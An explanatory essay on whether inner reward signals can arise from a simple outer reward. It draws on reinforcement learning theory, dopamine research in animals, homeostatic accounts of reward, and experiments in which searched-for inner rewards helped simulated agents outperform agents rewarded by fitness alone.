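# Whether inner reward signals can emerge from simple outer reward in machine learning

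## What outer and inner reward are, and what would count as emergence

Natural selection works by a single measure, fitness, which is roughly the number of an animal's offspring that survive to breed. Selection on fitness alone has produced animals with their own reward signals, such as hunger, thirst, pain and the pleasure of eating. No animal can observe its fitness, but these signals guide its behavior from minute to minute and teach it what to repeat and what to avoid.

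Machine learning has a comparable arrangement in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The score can be very simple. A designer may give a chess program one point for a win and nothing for anything else, then let it play millions of games. The trained program must contain something that makes it play well. This might be a huge set of learned responses to particular positions, or a running estimate of who is winning. It might also be an internal signal, closer to what animals have, that rewards capturing a queen for its own sake and from which the program keeps learning. The question is whether such a signal can arise when nobody has built it in.

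The *outer reward* is the score that determines how a designer or natural selection changes a learning system from outside. In evolution, the outer reward is fitness, which in a simulation can be any score the experimenter chooses. An *inner reward* is a signal, computed inside the system, that rates events as good or bad and thereby drives the system's learning. The requirement that the signal drive learning excludes more than it seems to, for reasons that depend on how reinforcement learning works.

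### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

The learner, or *agent*, interacts with its surroundings in a series of time steps. At each step it is in some *state*, such as a position on the board. It takes an *action*, such as a move, and receives a number called the *reward*. Its rule for choosing actions in each state is its *policy*. Learning means changing the policy to get more reward over the long run.

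"The long run" has an exact meaning. The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, delaying a reward by two steps multiplies its value by 0.81.

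Rare rewards are hard to learn from. A chess game may last eighty moves before the single point arrives, and the point doesn't show which moves led to it. The usual remedy is a *value estimate*, a learned prediction $V(s)$ of the return from state $s$. Reward reflects only what has just happened, so a position one move short of checkmate brings a reward of zero, but its value is close to 1 because a win is likely to follow.

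The agent can improve its value estimates without waiting for the game to end. Sutton gave the first formal results on the method in 1988: compare each prediction with the next one, rather than with the final outcome. The gap between them is the *prediction error*, or temporal-difference (TD) error:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

In words, $\delta_t$ is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old state. It is zero when things went as expected. The agent then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the better one, $V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$, where $\alpha$ (alpha) sets the size of the correction.

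A toy game has three positions in a row, A, B and C, and leaving C earns a win worth 1. $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and every estimate starts at zero.

| Game | Error leaving A | Error leaving B | Error leaving C | V(A), V(B), V(C) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0, 0.225, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.2025 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.101, 0.45, 0.875 |

In the first game, only the winning step produces an error. In the second, the step from B to C brings no reward, but C's estimated value is now 0.5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and B's estimate rises by half of that. With each game, the win affects the estimate one position further back. After many games the estimates settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and every error goes to zero, although the win still gives a reward of 1 each time.

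Now suppose the designer stops rewarding wins. The error on leaving C becomes 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and V(C) drops to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. The values of B and A fall after it. V(C) only predicted the designer's reward, so it decays toward zero once that reward stops.

Prediction errors can train the policy as well as the forecast. In one common design, a positive error makes the agent more likely to repeat the action that came before it, and a negative error makes the agent less likely to. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes this design and distinguishes the "critic", which issues the reward, from the "adaptive critic", which learns to predict it. The adaptive critic is easy to mistake for a source of reward because a rise in predicted return can strengthen an action just as reward does. Psychologists make the same distinction between primary rewards,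 such as food, and secondary ones, such as a sound that an animal has learned to associate with food.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

Natural selection acts on an animal's whole life rather than on each move, and the animal does its own learning while it lives. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares this to a Pac-Man program in which one algorithm turns pixels into moves and a separate learning algorithm edits it so that it tends to play better. In biology, the brain is the algorithm that turns sensations into movements, and natural selection edits it.

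The parallel is imperfect because a brain learns while it lives, and the typical Pac-Man player doesn't learn while it plays. The player is a neural network, a large web of simple units whose connection strengths, the *weights*, determine how it responds to any input, and its weights stay fixed once training ends. It therefore helps to reserve the word "loop" for processes that learn or search. The *outer loop* is the slow search across many agents or lifetimes, and the *inner loop* is the fast learning within one agent's lifetime. A Pac-Man player that learns nothing while it plays has no inner loop, however good it is, so an inner reward would have no learning to drive.

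OpenAI's *Evolved Policy Gradients* shows both loops clearly. In the inner loop, an agent learns one task from scratch, such as moving a gripper to a particular spot. It learns by reducing a "loss", a formula that converts its experience into corrections. The outer loop measures how much return the agent achieved after learning and adjusts the formula so that the next agent learns better.

An inner loop can learn without changing any weights. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a T-shaped maze where the reward switches between the left and right arms every so often. The learner is a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next and so serves as a memory. Training produces a network that keeps count of recent failures. With its weights fixed, it switches to the right arm after a few empty trips to the left, and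 keeps going right until the failures build up again.

The same essay explains why two loops might be better than one. If the only feedback a business received was whether it went bankrupt, its owner would have one bit of information about millions or billions of decisions. Death and defeat in a game are also definitive feedback, but nearly useless for working out which decision was at fault. An inner signal arrives far more often and supports much faster learning, but it may track the wrong thing. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) similarly describes evolved reward functions as converting distant pressure on fitness into immediate pressure on behaviour. This conversion can go wrong, and AI safety researchers discuss the equivalent problem in machines as inner alignment.

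### Why "inner" has to mean more than "inside"

The standard diagram of reinforcement learning shows an agent receiving reward from its environment. Singh and colleagues call it "seriously misleading" to read the agent as an animal and the environment as the world around it. Sugar is in the outside world, but the animal's own nervous system produces the signal that makes sugar worth seeking. On their account, all of an animal's rewards are internal, and the distinction between internal and external reward is not useful.

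Barto explains that the theory's "agent" is only the component of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning. Everything else, including the rest of the body, belongs to that component's environment. A pat on the head can trigger a reward signal, as can a drink of water if the animal is thirsty or even the recall of a memory with nothing happening outside, but in each case the signal starts within the organism.

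A signal should be called "inner reward" when the system's own machinery determines which events count as good, instead of relaying a score that something else worked out, and the system then learns from the result. Being located inside the system is not enough. A programmer could copy the scoring code from the chess game into the chess player, and the reward would then be inside the player even though nothing had emerged.

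A second mark of reward distinguishes it from value. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat reward and value as the products of two nested searches. The outer search finds a reward function that reflects what is true across all the environments the agents face, while learning within a lifetime finds values that reflect what is true of one environment. Drinking relieved thirst wherever an animal's ancestors lived, so selection could build in a reward for drinking. The location of the nearest stream differs from valley to valley, so each animal has to learn it.

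### Three things that look alike

Researchers have reported "rewards" inside learning systems for decades, and the reports concern at least three different things.

In one type of experiment, the designer gives the agent a *reward module*, a part set aside to hold a reward function, and a search then finds the function to put in it. The experiments of Singh and colleagues are of this type. Their agents learned from whatever reward function the experimenters installed, and the experimenters looked for the one that led to the highest fitness. Only the content of the inner reward emerges in this setup, because the designer chose to include a reward and a procedure that learns from it. Such experiments can be very informative about which inner rewards serve a given outer reward, but they cannot show that a system would develop an inner reward without the designer building it in.

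An *undesigned inner reward* would be a reward signal that arises in a network with no such module and drives the network's learning within its lifetime. This is the strongest form of emergence, because an inner loop and a rating of events for it to learn from must develop together. The maze network has the inner loop, but whether it also has the rating depends on its inputs. Many experimenters feed the reward to the network as an input that is 1 when the trip succeeds and 0 when it fails. Such a network has learned how to learn from a score, but the score is still the designer's. Another network might receive only the camera image, in which cheese is a yellow patch like any other. If it still treats finding the patch as success and changes its later choices accordingly, the rating of cheese as good comes from the network itself.

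The third thing is an ordinary value estimate, which guides choices but does not itself cause learning. A chess program may compute a number that rises when its position improves, and may pick the moves that raise it. If the weights are fixed, the number only ranks the options, and the program will play its thousandth game as well as its first. During training, the designer's algorithm may also use the number to compute prediction errors and correct the weights. Even then, that algorithm is outside the network, and the outer reward determines what the network learns.

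### Four tests

Four tests help sort out these cases, mostly by checking whether a signal is an inner reward or a value estimate. They do not separate a reward module from an undesigned inner reward, since both should pass. That distinction depends on whether the designer built the system with a place set aside for reward from the start.

*Readout* concerns whether an observer can recover the signal from the system's internal activity. With a reward module this is easy, because the designer knows where it is. In other networks researchers generally use a probe, a small model trained to estimate a quantity from the internal activity. Reward, value and prediction error tend to rise and fall together, so a probe meant to detect one of them may be detecting another. Timing helps to tell them apart. In the toy game, once learning is complete, the value is high before the win, the reward is 1 at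 the win, and the prediction error at the win is zero. The sign of the signal helps much less because, as Singh and colleagues point out, adding a constant to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, at least when the agent cannot alter how long it lives. For example, an agent that rates two events at −1 and −5 has the same preference as one that rates them at 5 and 1.

A signal passes the *steering* test if changing it changes behaviour. Many readable signals fail. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* cites reports from patients given morphine after pain had begun, who often said that the pain was as intense as ever but that they no longer minded it. It also recounts a failed attempt to build artificial pain for people who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. Gloves and socks measured heat and pressure and gave a warning, but the patients who received the warning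 ignored it whenever carrying on was more convenient.

Passing this test proves little, though, because value estimates pass it too. If an experimenter raises the value estimate of a state, the agent heads there at once. In the simplest agents, a change in reward affects behavior only after further learning. This difference is less clear in animals. Barto describes a 1971 experiment in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter then tested them well fed, they slowed down immediately, with no chance to learn that the food had become less rewarding.

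*Teaching*, the most important test, is whether the signal drives learning. The experimenter raises the signal artificially each time the agent does something pointless, such as turning left at a certain wall, and then stops interfering. If the agent still turns left more often than it did before the experiment, it has learned from the signal. Neuroscientists have done much the same with mice, using light to switch on cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. With an artificial agent, the experimenter must also switch off the outer loop, because otherwise any improvement might come from the designer's algorithm. A value estimate in a network that no longer learns fails this test by definition, however strongly it steers behavior.

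*Persistence* means that the signal keeps rating events, and keeps driving learning, after the outer reward has gone. Testing for it requires stopping the outer loop and also removing any score that the agent receives as an input. The test distinguishes an inner reward from a learned value, which can also drive learning within a lifetime. Psychologists faced the same problem with curiosity. One influential theory held that animals explore only because exploring has led to food or safety in the past, which would make exploration a secondary reward. Singh and colleagues review the evidence that turned most psychologists against the idea. Secondary rewards lose their effect unless they are often paired with the primary reward again, just as V(C) fades in the toy game, whereas the chance to explore keeps motivating animals without such pairing. Children also start exploring very soon after birth,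 before they could have learned that it pays off. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues gave the agents 10,000 time steps in which no fitness was available, so the agents could learn something useful only from a reward for something else.

The test has to run while the agent is still learning, because a frozen value estimate persists only because nothing in the agent changes. An inner reward doesn't have to persist forever. If the outer loop restarts, it can remove an inner reward that no longer helps increase outer reward, which in nature takes generations.

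## How evolution put reward signals inside animals

An animal's genes guide the growth of a nervous system in which some sensory events set off a "good" inner reward signal and others a "bad" one. Animals whose signals train them well during their lives leave more offspring, so the genes behind those signals become more common. Nothing inside the animal has to represent offspring or fitness for this to happen.

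The ability to learn would not be enough without suitable ratings. Imagine two animals that learn equally fast, one born with a circuit that rates sweet tastes as good and the other with a circuit that rates bitter tastes as good. The first becomes skilled at finding ripe fruit, while the second becomes skilled at finding bitter plants. Because many bitter plants are poisonous, learning faster would make the second animal die sooner.

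Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, calls fitness the "distal" function of reward, and learning, approach, choice and pleasure its "proximal" functions. He also points out that animals have no sense organ that detects reward the way the eye detects light. Receptors in the gut and liver detect glucose and fatty acids, but the value of a mouthful of sugar depends on whether the animal has just eaten. The brain has to work out that value, and Schultz suspects this is efficient because so many different things can be rewarding and an animal's needs keep changing.

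Some ratings are innate, so a newborn mammal responds to sweetness, warmth and pain as good or bad without first learning what follows from them. Others are learned, like the secondary rewards of the previous section. Schultz notes that animals learn to value most foods, even though food is a basic need. Probably only a few tastes and the body's response to nutrients are innate, and the appeal of a particular fruit is learned later.

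### Why genes specify cues

Reproduction itself would make a poor reward signal, because an animal cannot sense its fitness, and the effects of any one act on its fitness arrive late and mixed up with luck. A mouse that finds a rich patch of seeds may raise more young some weeks later, but by then it has done thousands of other things, and an owl or a late frost may have wiped out the benefit. By the time it is clear whether those young will breed, the mouse has done most of its learning and may be dead. A sweet taste, by contrast, arrives within a second of the bite, and for most of the animal's ancestors it was a fairly reliable sign of energy.

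Even cues have to be detectable by a circuit before the animal has learned anything. The essay *Reward Function Design* compares a big spider in view with one that a person only has reason to believe is nearby, which is also dangerous. The genome can build a detector for the first, because a spider's shape and movement follow a pattern, but no fixed circuit can detect a belief. An animal with only the first detector would feel better as soon as it shut its eyes, and would eventually learn that an unseen spider is fine. The essay proposes a learned predictor before the reward signal, which extends the bad rating from seen spiders to expected ones. If this hypothesis about the brain is right, the genome supplies only the starting point of an animal's reward function, and learning extends it.

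A cue can also keep triggering reward when it no longer predicts fitness, as with tasty food. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review, reports that people and animals often overeat very palatable food when they are not hungry. In some cases, the urge to eat it is strongest when they are already full. This counts against older theories that explained eating for pleasure as a response to some nutritional shortage. The taste still triggers the reward, although the extra energy is no longer useful and may do harm.

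### Dopamine and the prediction error

The best evidence on how reward trains an animal comes from midbrain cells that release dopamine. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine cells in awake monkeys. The cells fired a short burst when a monkey touched a small piece of apple or received a little fruit juice. Unpleasant events, such as a puff of air on the hand or salt water in the mouth, produced no burst.

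In one task a small light came on, and the monkey had to touch a lever to get juice. At first most of the cells fired just after the juice. After several days of training they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, the cells' firing dropped below its resting rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Between 55 and 80 percent of the cells behaved in these ways.

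The pattern matches the prediction error (reward plus new value minus old value). Suppose the juice is worth 1 and the delay is short enough to ignore discounting.

| Moment | Reward | Value after | Value before | Prediction error | Dopamine cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | burst |
| Juice, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no change |
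| Juice fails to come, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | dip |

The burst at the light persists because no earlier cue predicts the light. In the previous section's toy game, every error faded to zero only because the calculation began after the game had started.

The animal's inner reward is the entry in the table's "Reward" column. It does not seem to be dopamine, since the dopamine cells no longer respond to the juice after training, even though the juice is just as much a reward as before. In the model that Schultz and colleagues propose, the number in that column reaches the dopamine cells from elsewhere in the brain, but where it comes from is much less well understood. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. The most famous evidence about reward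 in the brain is therefore mainly about how animals learn from ratings, and we can learn rather little from it about the ratings themselves, which evolution is supposed to have supplied.

The evidence that dopamine drives learning is strong. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will normally learn nothing about a sound added to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Steinberg and colleagues overcame this effect, called "blocking", by using light to activate the rats' dopamine cells. The artificial burst of activity had the same effect as a surprise, and the rats learned about the added cue. When other researchers briefly suppressed the cells, the effect was like that of a disappointment. Mice will also press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine cells, and *Striatal Dopamine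 Signals and Reward Learning* reports that some keep pressing even when each press also shocks their feet. Dopamine therefore passes the teaching test, though it does so as a prediction error that carries a reward's influence.

The learning machinery also seems to be in place before an animal needs it for any particular task. In the 2025 preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard stimulated a set of neurons in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine and sends signals back to the dopamine cells. In untrained mice, each pulse of stimulation produced a quick burst in the dopamine cells and then a delayed dip. The burst reflects what is happening now and the dip reflects what has just happened, so together they amount to subtracting the old value from the new one. The balance between burst and dip would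 set the discount factor, γ.

"Hardwired" may be a little strong, because although the mice had never done the task, they had presumably been eating and drinking all their lives, and that experience could have shaped some of the wiring. Kauê Costa, who took no part in the work, also told Mesa that other brain regions could have been contributing, since the mice were awake.

### What recent experiments have put in doubt

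The match between dopamine and prediction error is among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but the theory built on it faces stronger challenges now than at any time since 1997. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave thirsty mice a short tone followed by sugar water, with one minute between trials for one group and ten minutes for the other. On the standard account, each pairing of tone and sugar water corrects the mouse's estimate of reward by some fraction of the error, so the group with more pairings per day should learn sooner.

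Mice with one-minute gaps between pairings of a tone and a reward needed 94 pairings on average before they began licking at the tone, and mice with ten-minute gaps needed 8.8. Both groups therefore took about the same total time to learn, even though one had about a tenth as many pairings. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after about 36 pairings in the one-minute group and 3.6 in the ten-minute group. Burke and colleagues argue that when a reward arrives, the brain looks back at which events tend to come before it, and that each reward counts for more if rewards are rare.

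Another mouse experiment supports the prediction-error model instead. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), researchers gave mice extra rewards between trials. When no cue preceded these rewards, the mice licked less at the original cue and their dopamine response to it shrank. When the extra rewards had their own cue, licking and the dopamine response to the original cue did not change. A prediction-error model explains this if it assigns the wait between trials its own value, but a leading backward-looking model does not. Neither side has yet explained both sets of results.

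A more basic challenge concerns what dopamine is for. Dudhabhate and Costa review experiments in which dopamine helped animals learn that one neutral event follows another, without any reward. They also stress that dopamine cells differ from one another and that many do not look like prediction-error cells. They expect the field either to improve the standard theory a great deal or to give it up. The evidence is consistent with dopamine helping animals learn from reward, but it raises the possibility that the system evolved for learning about the world more generally, with reward as one of several uses.

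### Liking and wanting

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the psychologist Kent Berridge divides reward into "liking" (the pleasure of having something), "wanting" (the urge to get it) and learning. Everyday talk of reward combines the first two. Berridge argues that wanting depends on the large dopamine system, while liking comes from a few small, fragile "hotspots" outside it.

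Animals cannot report pleasure, so researchers put sugar solution in their mouths and watch for reactions such as rhythmic tongue movements. Peciña and Berridge injected a drug that acts on opioid receptors at many points in one part of the striatum, and recorded both these reactions and how much the animals ate. At one site of about one cubic millimeter, the drug tripled the "liking" reactions to sugar. At another site it reduced them, and elsewhere it left them unchanged. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that injections at every site made the animals eat two to eight times their usual amount, even where the drug did not increase "liking" reactions.

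Facial reactions are indirect evidence of pleasure, but the separation between the two measures does not depend on what the animal feels. The separation also helps clarify what to look for in a machine, because an inner reward need not involve pleasure. Schultz doubts that a monkey feels a rush of pleasure at each of the hundreds of 0.1-milliliter drops of water it drinks in a morning, yet monkeys in the laboratory learn from such drops.

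### What is known about the origin, and what is inferred

Researchers have found prediction-error signals in monkeys, rats, mice and humans. Rodents and primates share an ancestor that probably lived in the time of the dinosaurs, so the system is likely at least that old, unless it evolved more than once. This sample of animals is narrow and leaves out insects, octopuses and fish. Schultz argues that rewards require brains, which sponges and plants lack. That conflicts with his passing remark that rewards are as old as multicellular life, though useful things to eat may be that old.

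Why such circuits evolved is even less certain. Experiments on living animals show that reward signals exist and cause learning. To show that the circuits spread *because* they improved learning, biologists would need to compare the number of offspring of early animals with and without them, which is possible only in simulation. Instead, biologists argue from usefulness: animals that learn where the food is should leave more young, and circuits this elaborate are unlikely to be accidents. This argument is reasonable, but Schultz uses a weak version of it when he reasons that rewards such as play and exploration must bring benefits that outweigh their drawbacks because they have survived selection. The same could be said of any trait that still exists, including traits that spread by chance or as side effects.

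There are also rival explanations of the benefit. In a 2026 preprint, *Phasic Dopamine Drives Conditioned Responding Beyond Its Role in Learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues argue that dopamine also helps produce the learned response in the moment. Perhaps the system first helped animals move toward food and only later helped them learn. For these reasons, it is safer to say that natural selection seemingly produced inner rewards to make animals learn what served their fitness. This is the leading explanation and probably right in outline, but nobody has observed it happening.

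### Bodily regulation as the source of reward

A different tradition, the homeostatic account, derives reward from the regulation of the body. An animal stays alive only while its temperature, water, salt and blood sugar remain within limits, and it has mechanisms that push each back toward a preferred level, or setpoint. On this account, an event is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its setpoints.

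Keramati and Gutkin put the idea into mathematical form in 2014. In the simplest case there is one bodily quantity $h$, such as water, with a setpoint $h^*$. The drive is the distance between them, and the reward is the amount by which an event shrinks that distance:

$$R = |h^* - h_{\text{before}}| - |h^* - h_{\text{after}}|$$

An animal that is 5 units short of water and drinks 3 gets a reward of 5 − 2 = 3. If it drinks the same 3 units when it is at its setpoint, the reward is 0 − 3 = −3. The formula explains why water is pleasant at one moment and unpleasant at another, which a fixed list of good and bad events does not.

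Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, consider this account better grounded than one that assumes a reward function, but they think it leaves the setpoints unexplained. The usual explanation is evolution, but evolution needs things that already maintain and copy themselves, so they look to physics for how such things first arose. They propose a pair of chemical processes, one that builds catalysts and one that builds a container, each creating the conditions the other needs to continue. They acknowledge that they have not shown how anything similar would work in a brain.

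They also doubt that one number can represent an animal's needs. Several drives can be added together, but many bodily quantities have lethal limits, so an animal has to keep them within bounds rather than maximize or minimize them. Suppose a rich feeding ground yields 10 units of food a day at a 4 percent risk of death, a safe one yields 4 units at no risk, and the animal can tolerate an average risk of 2 percent. Its best plan is to visit each half the time, for an average of 7 units. A single reward that subtracts a fixed penalty for each percent of risk can never make that mixture better than every other plan. The animal should always go to the rich ground if the penalty is below 1.5 units and always to the safe one if it is above 1.5, while at exactly 1.5 every plan scores the same.

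The homeostatic account does not easily explain rewards that correct no deficit. Wild mice that find a running wheel will run in it repeatedly without any external reward, and people eat dessert when they are full. Berridge proposes that hunger works mainly by making food more attractive, rather than by being an unpleasant state that eating relieves. Schultz takes a middle position. He accepts that reward systems evolved to regulate the body, but argues that present shortages are handled mostly by the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. In his view, the reward system has a separate role, which is to get an animal to find food and water before it runs short. A rule that only reacted to deficits would do this badly.

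If bodily regulation did come first, animals are a weaker precedent for machines than they appear. Natural selection could build ratings of good and bad on organisms that already had to keep certain quantities within limits. A chess program trained on wins and losses has no such quantities. Hamidi and Deacon go further and argue that a system whose reward an engineer supplied hardly has goals of its own, and that a proper theory of agents must start from bodies that can fail to survive. A network could fall short of this demanding standard for having goals and still compute ratings of events and learn from them.

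## Why an inner reward can serve the outer goal better than the goal itself

Animals learn from sweetness, thirst and pain partly because they cannot sense their own fitness. In a simulation, the experimenter can compute an agent's fitness at every step and use it as the reward, so that the agent learns from exactly what the outer loop scores. But in experiments published from 2009 onwards, Singh and colleagues found that agents often earn far more fitness when they learn from a different reward.

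### The optimal reward framework

In ordinary reinforcement learning, one reward function both scores the agent and teaches it. The optimal reward framework separates these jobs. Fitness remains the score, and a search looks for the reward function that teaches best. Singh and colleagues define the best reward function for an agent $A$ as

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(\mathcal{E})} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E \rangle} \, [F(h)]$$

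In the formula, a history $h$ is the full record of what an agent observed and did in one lifetime, and $F(h)$ is the agent's fitness over that lifetime. $A$ is the learning algorithm and everything else about the agent except its reward. $\langle A(r_A), E \rangle$ means that this agent lives in environment $E$ and learns from reward function $r_A$. $P(\mathcal{E})$ is the probability of each environment in the set $\mathcal{E}$. The two $\mathbb{E}$ symbols with subscripts are averages, one over the lives the agent might lead in a single environment and the other over environments. $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of candidate reward functions, and arg max picks the candidate with the highest average fitness.

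Suppose an agent is equally likely to be born in a wet place or a dry one. A reward function that leads to a fitness of 10 in the wet place and 0 in the dry one averages 5. One that leads to 6 in both places averages 6, so it is better.

The candidates must include the fitness-based reward, which the agent receives for exactly the events that raise its fitness. The best candidate therefore does at least as well as the fitness-based reward by definition. Only experiments can show whether another candidate does better, and by how much.

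### The hungry-thirsty experiment

The first experiment uses a 6 by 6 grid. Barriers divide it into four rooms, with gaps the agent can pass through. One corner has food and another has water. Their positions differ between environments but stay fixed for an agent's whole life. The agent can move, eat and drink. Eating leaves it fed for one time step and adds one to its fitness. Drinking removes thirst, which then has a 1 in 10 chance of returning at each step. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty.

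The agent learns by Q-learning, a method that keeps a value estimate for each action in each state and corrects it with prediction errors, much as in the toy game of the first section. Its reward could depend only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, which allows four combinations. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of assigning numbers between −1 and 1 to these combinations, in lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best was:

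| Condition of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The first two rows matter more than the other two, and they show that a hungry agent gets 0.04 less reward when it is also thirsty. In the other two rows, the agent gets more reward for being fed and thirsty than for being fed and not thirsty, but agents are fed so rarely that Singh and colleagues leave these rows out of their analysis of thirst.

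Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. The best penalty may be this small because it keeps a drink worth slightly less than a meal. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps, so it avoids roughly 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 in penalties, while a meal earns the agent 0.5. Other reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents earned less fitness because they didn't eat often enough.

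The thirst penalty helps because drinking improves the agent's reward immediately. With a fitness-based reward, the agent must first happen to drink, cross the grid and eat before thirst returns. The value of that meal then has to spread back along the route to the water, a little on each trip. The penalty shortens this process, although the agent still has to learn where the water is.

Part of the result arises because slightly negative rewards encourage exploration. The agents' value estimates start close to zero, so if ordinary steps bring a slightly negative reward, whatever an agent has already tried looks worse than what it hasn't. The simplest fitness-based function, which gives a positive reward for being fed and zero otherwise, cannot have this effect, and it did very poorly. But this effect doesn't explain the benefit of punishing thirst, because the best fitness-based function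 could also use negative rewards.

According to *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Booth and colleagues showed in 2023 that people find it hard to write a good reward for this small world by hand. The 2025 paper uses a modified version of the same world to test a tool for choosing between reward functions.

### A reward for opening boxes

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes one step after the agent opens the box, so the agent must eat at once. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step. The experimenters tried 54,000 candidate rewards, which could depend on hunger and the state of each box.

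In the version from the first section, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open, the state just after opening, and −0.05 otherwise. Agents therefore spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them, which an observer might call play. Once the food arrived, they ate at a nearly constant rate, while agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

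The two groups also learned different habits. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, which is longer than the average walk to the other box, so alternating between them usually works better. Agents with the best reward did this, while those with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. As with thirst, more of the behavior was not always better, since some reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time but neglect to eat.

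### Inner rewards make up for a learner's limits

Singh and colleagues attribute these results to the agents' short lives. With enough time in an unchanging environment, Q-learning with a simple fitness-based reward would find the behavior that earns the most fitness. The agents die long before that, so their lifetime fitness depends more on how quickly they learn than on what they would eventually learn.

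Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this explanation on other kinds of limits in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. A simulated bird looks for worms in a 3 by 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. There is one worm at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird plans by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it must look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. With a shorter lookahead, all moves from there seem equally worthless, so it picks one at random.

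The candidate inner rewards combined a reward for eating with a bonus for doing something the bird hadn't done lately. The bonus was $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. The bonus was 0 if the bird had last done so one step ago and 0.9 if ten steps ago. For each planning depth, the experimenters searched for the best mixture of the two.

No reward helped at a depth of zero, where the bird cannot plan. The bonus also didn't help at a depth of eight or more, where the bird already behaved perfectly when rewarded only for eating worms. At the depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal because it sent the bird on a systematic search whenever no worm was within its planning range. In some cases, a bird with the best inner reward did at least as well as one that looked two steps further ahead but was rewarded only for eating.

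The effect was much larger when the bird had no limit on how far ahead it could plan but could see a worm only by standing on it. Singh and colleagues found that, over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm, birds that moved at random ate about 61, and birds with the best inner reward ate about 409. The birds rewarded only for eating did worse than random because they had no memory of where they had searched. They kept going back to a place where they had once found food, even though no new worm could appear there until they had eaten one elsewhere. With the best inner reward, the bonus for novelty eventually outweighed the mistaken expectation of food, and the bird tried another corridor.

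Sorg and colleagues repeated this experiment with longer runs and added two worlds. In one, the bird cannot tell apart two locations in a dark room. In the other, a fan blows it away from the worm in a way that its model of the world cannot represent. The best inner reward for both worlds penalized the bird for going where its predictions were poor, so it took a longer but more predictable route.

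| What the bird cannot do | Worms per 1,000 steps, rewarded only for eating | With the best inner reward | With a better agent for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| See distant worms or remember where it has looked | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Tell two dark locations apart | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Represent how the wind depends on the worm | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the first row, the better agent keeps track of where the worm could be. In the other two, it avoids the places that cause trouble.

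These worlds somewhat favor the idea, because the researchers designed each one to expose a particular weakness and then included in the search a bonus that they expected to fix it. Two other results are more reassuring. The inner reward found for the windy world worked just as well in the dark-room world, so it wasn't specific to one map. The researchers also tried acrobot, a standard task they had not designed, in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. An inner reward for the height of the tip improved learning at every setting except the one with the coarsest value estimates.

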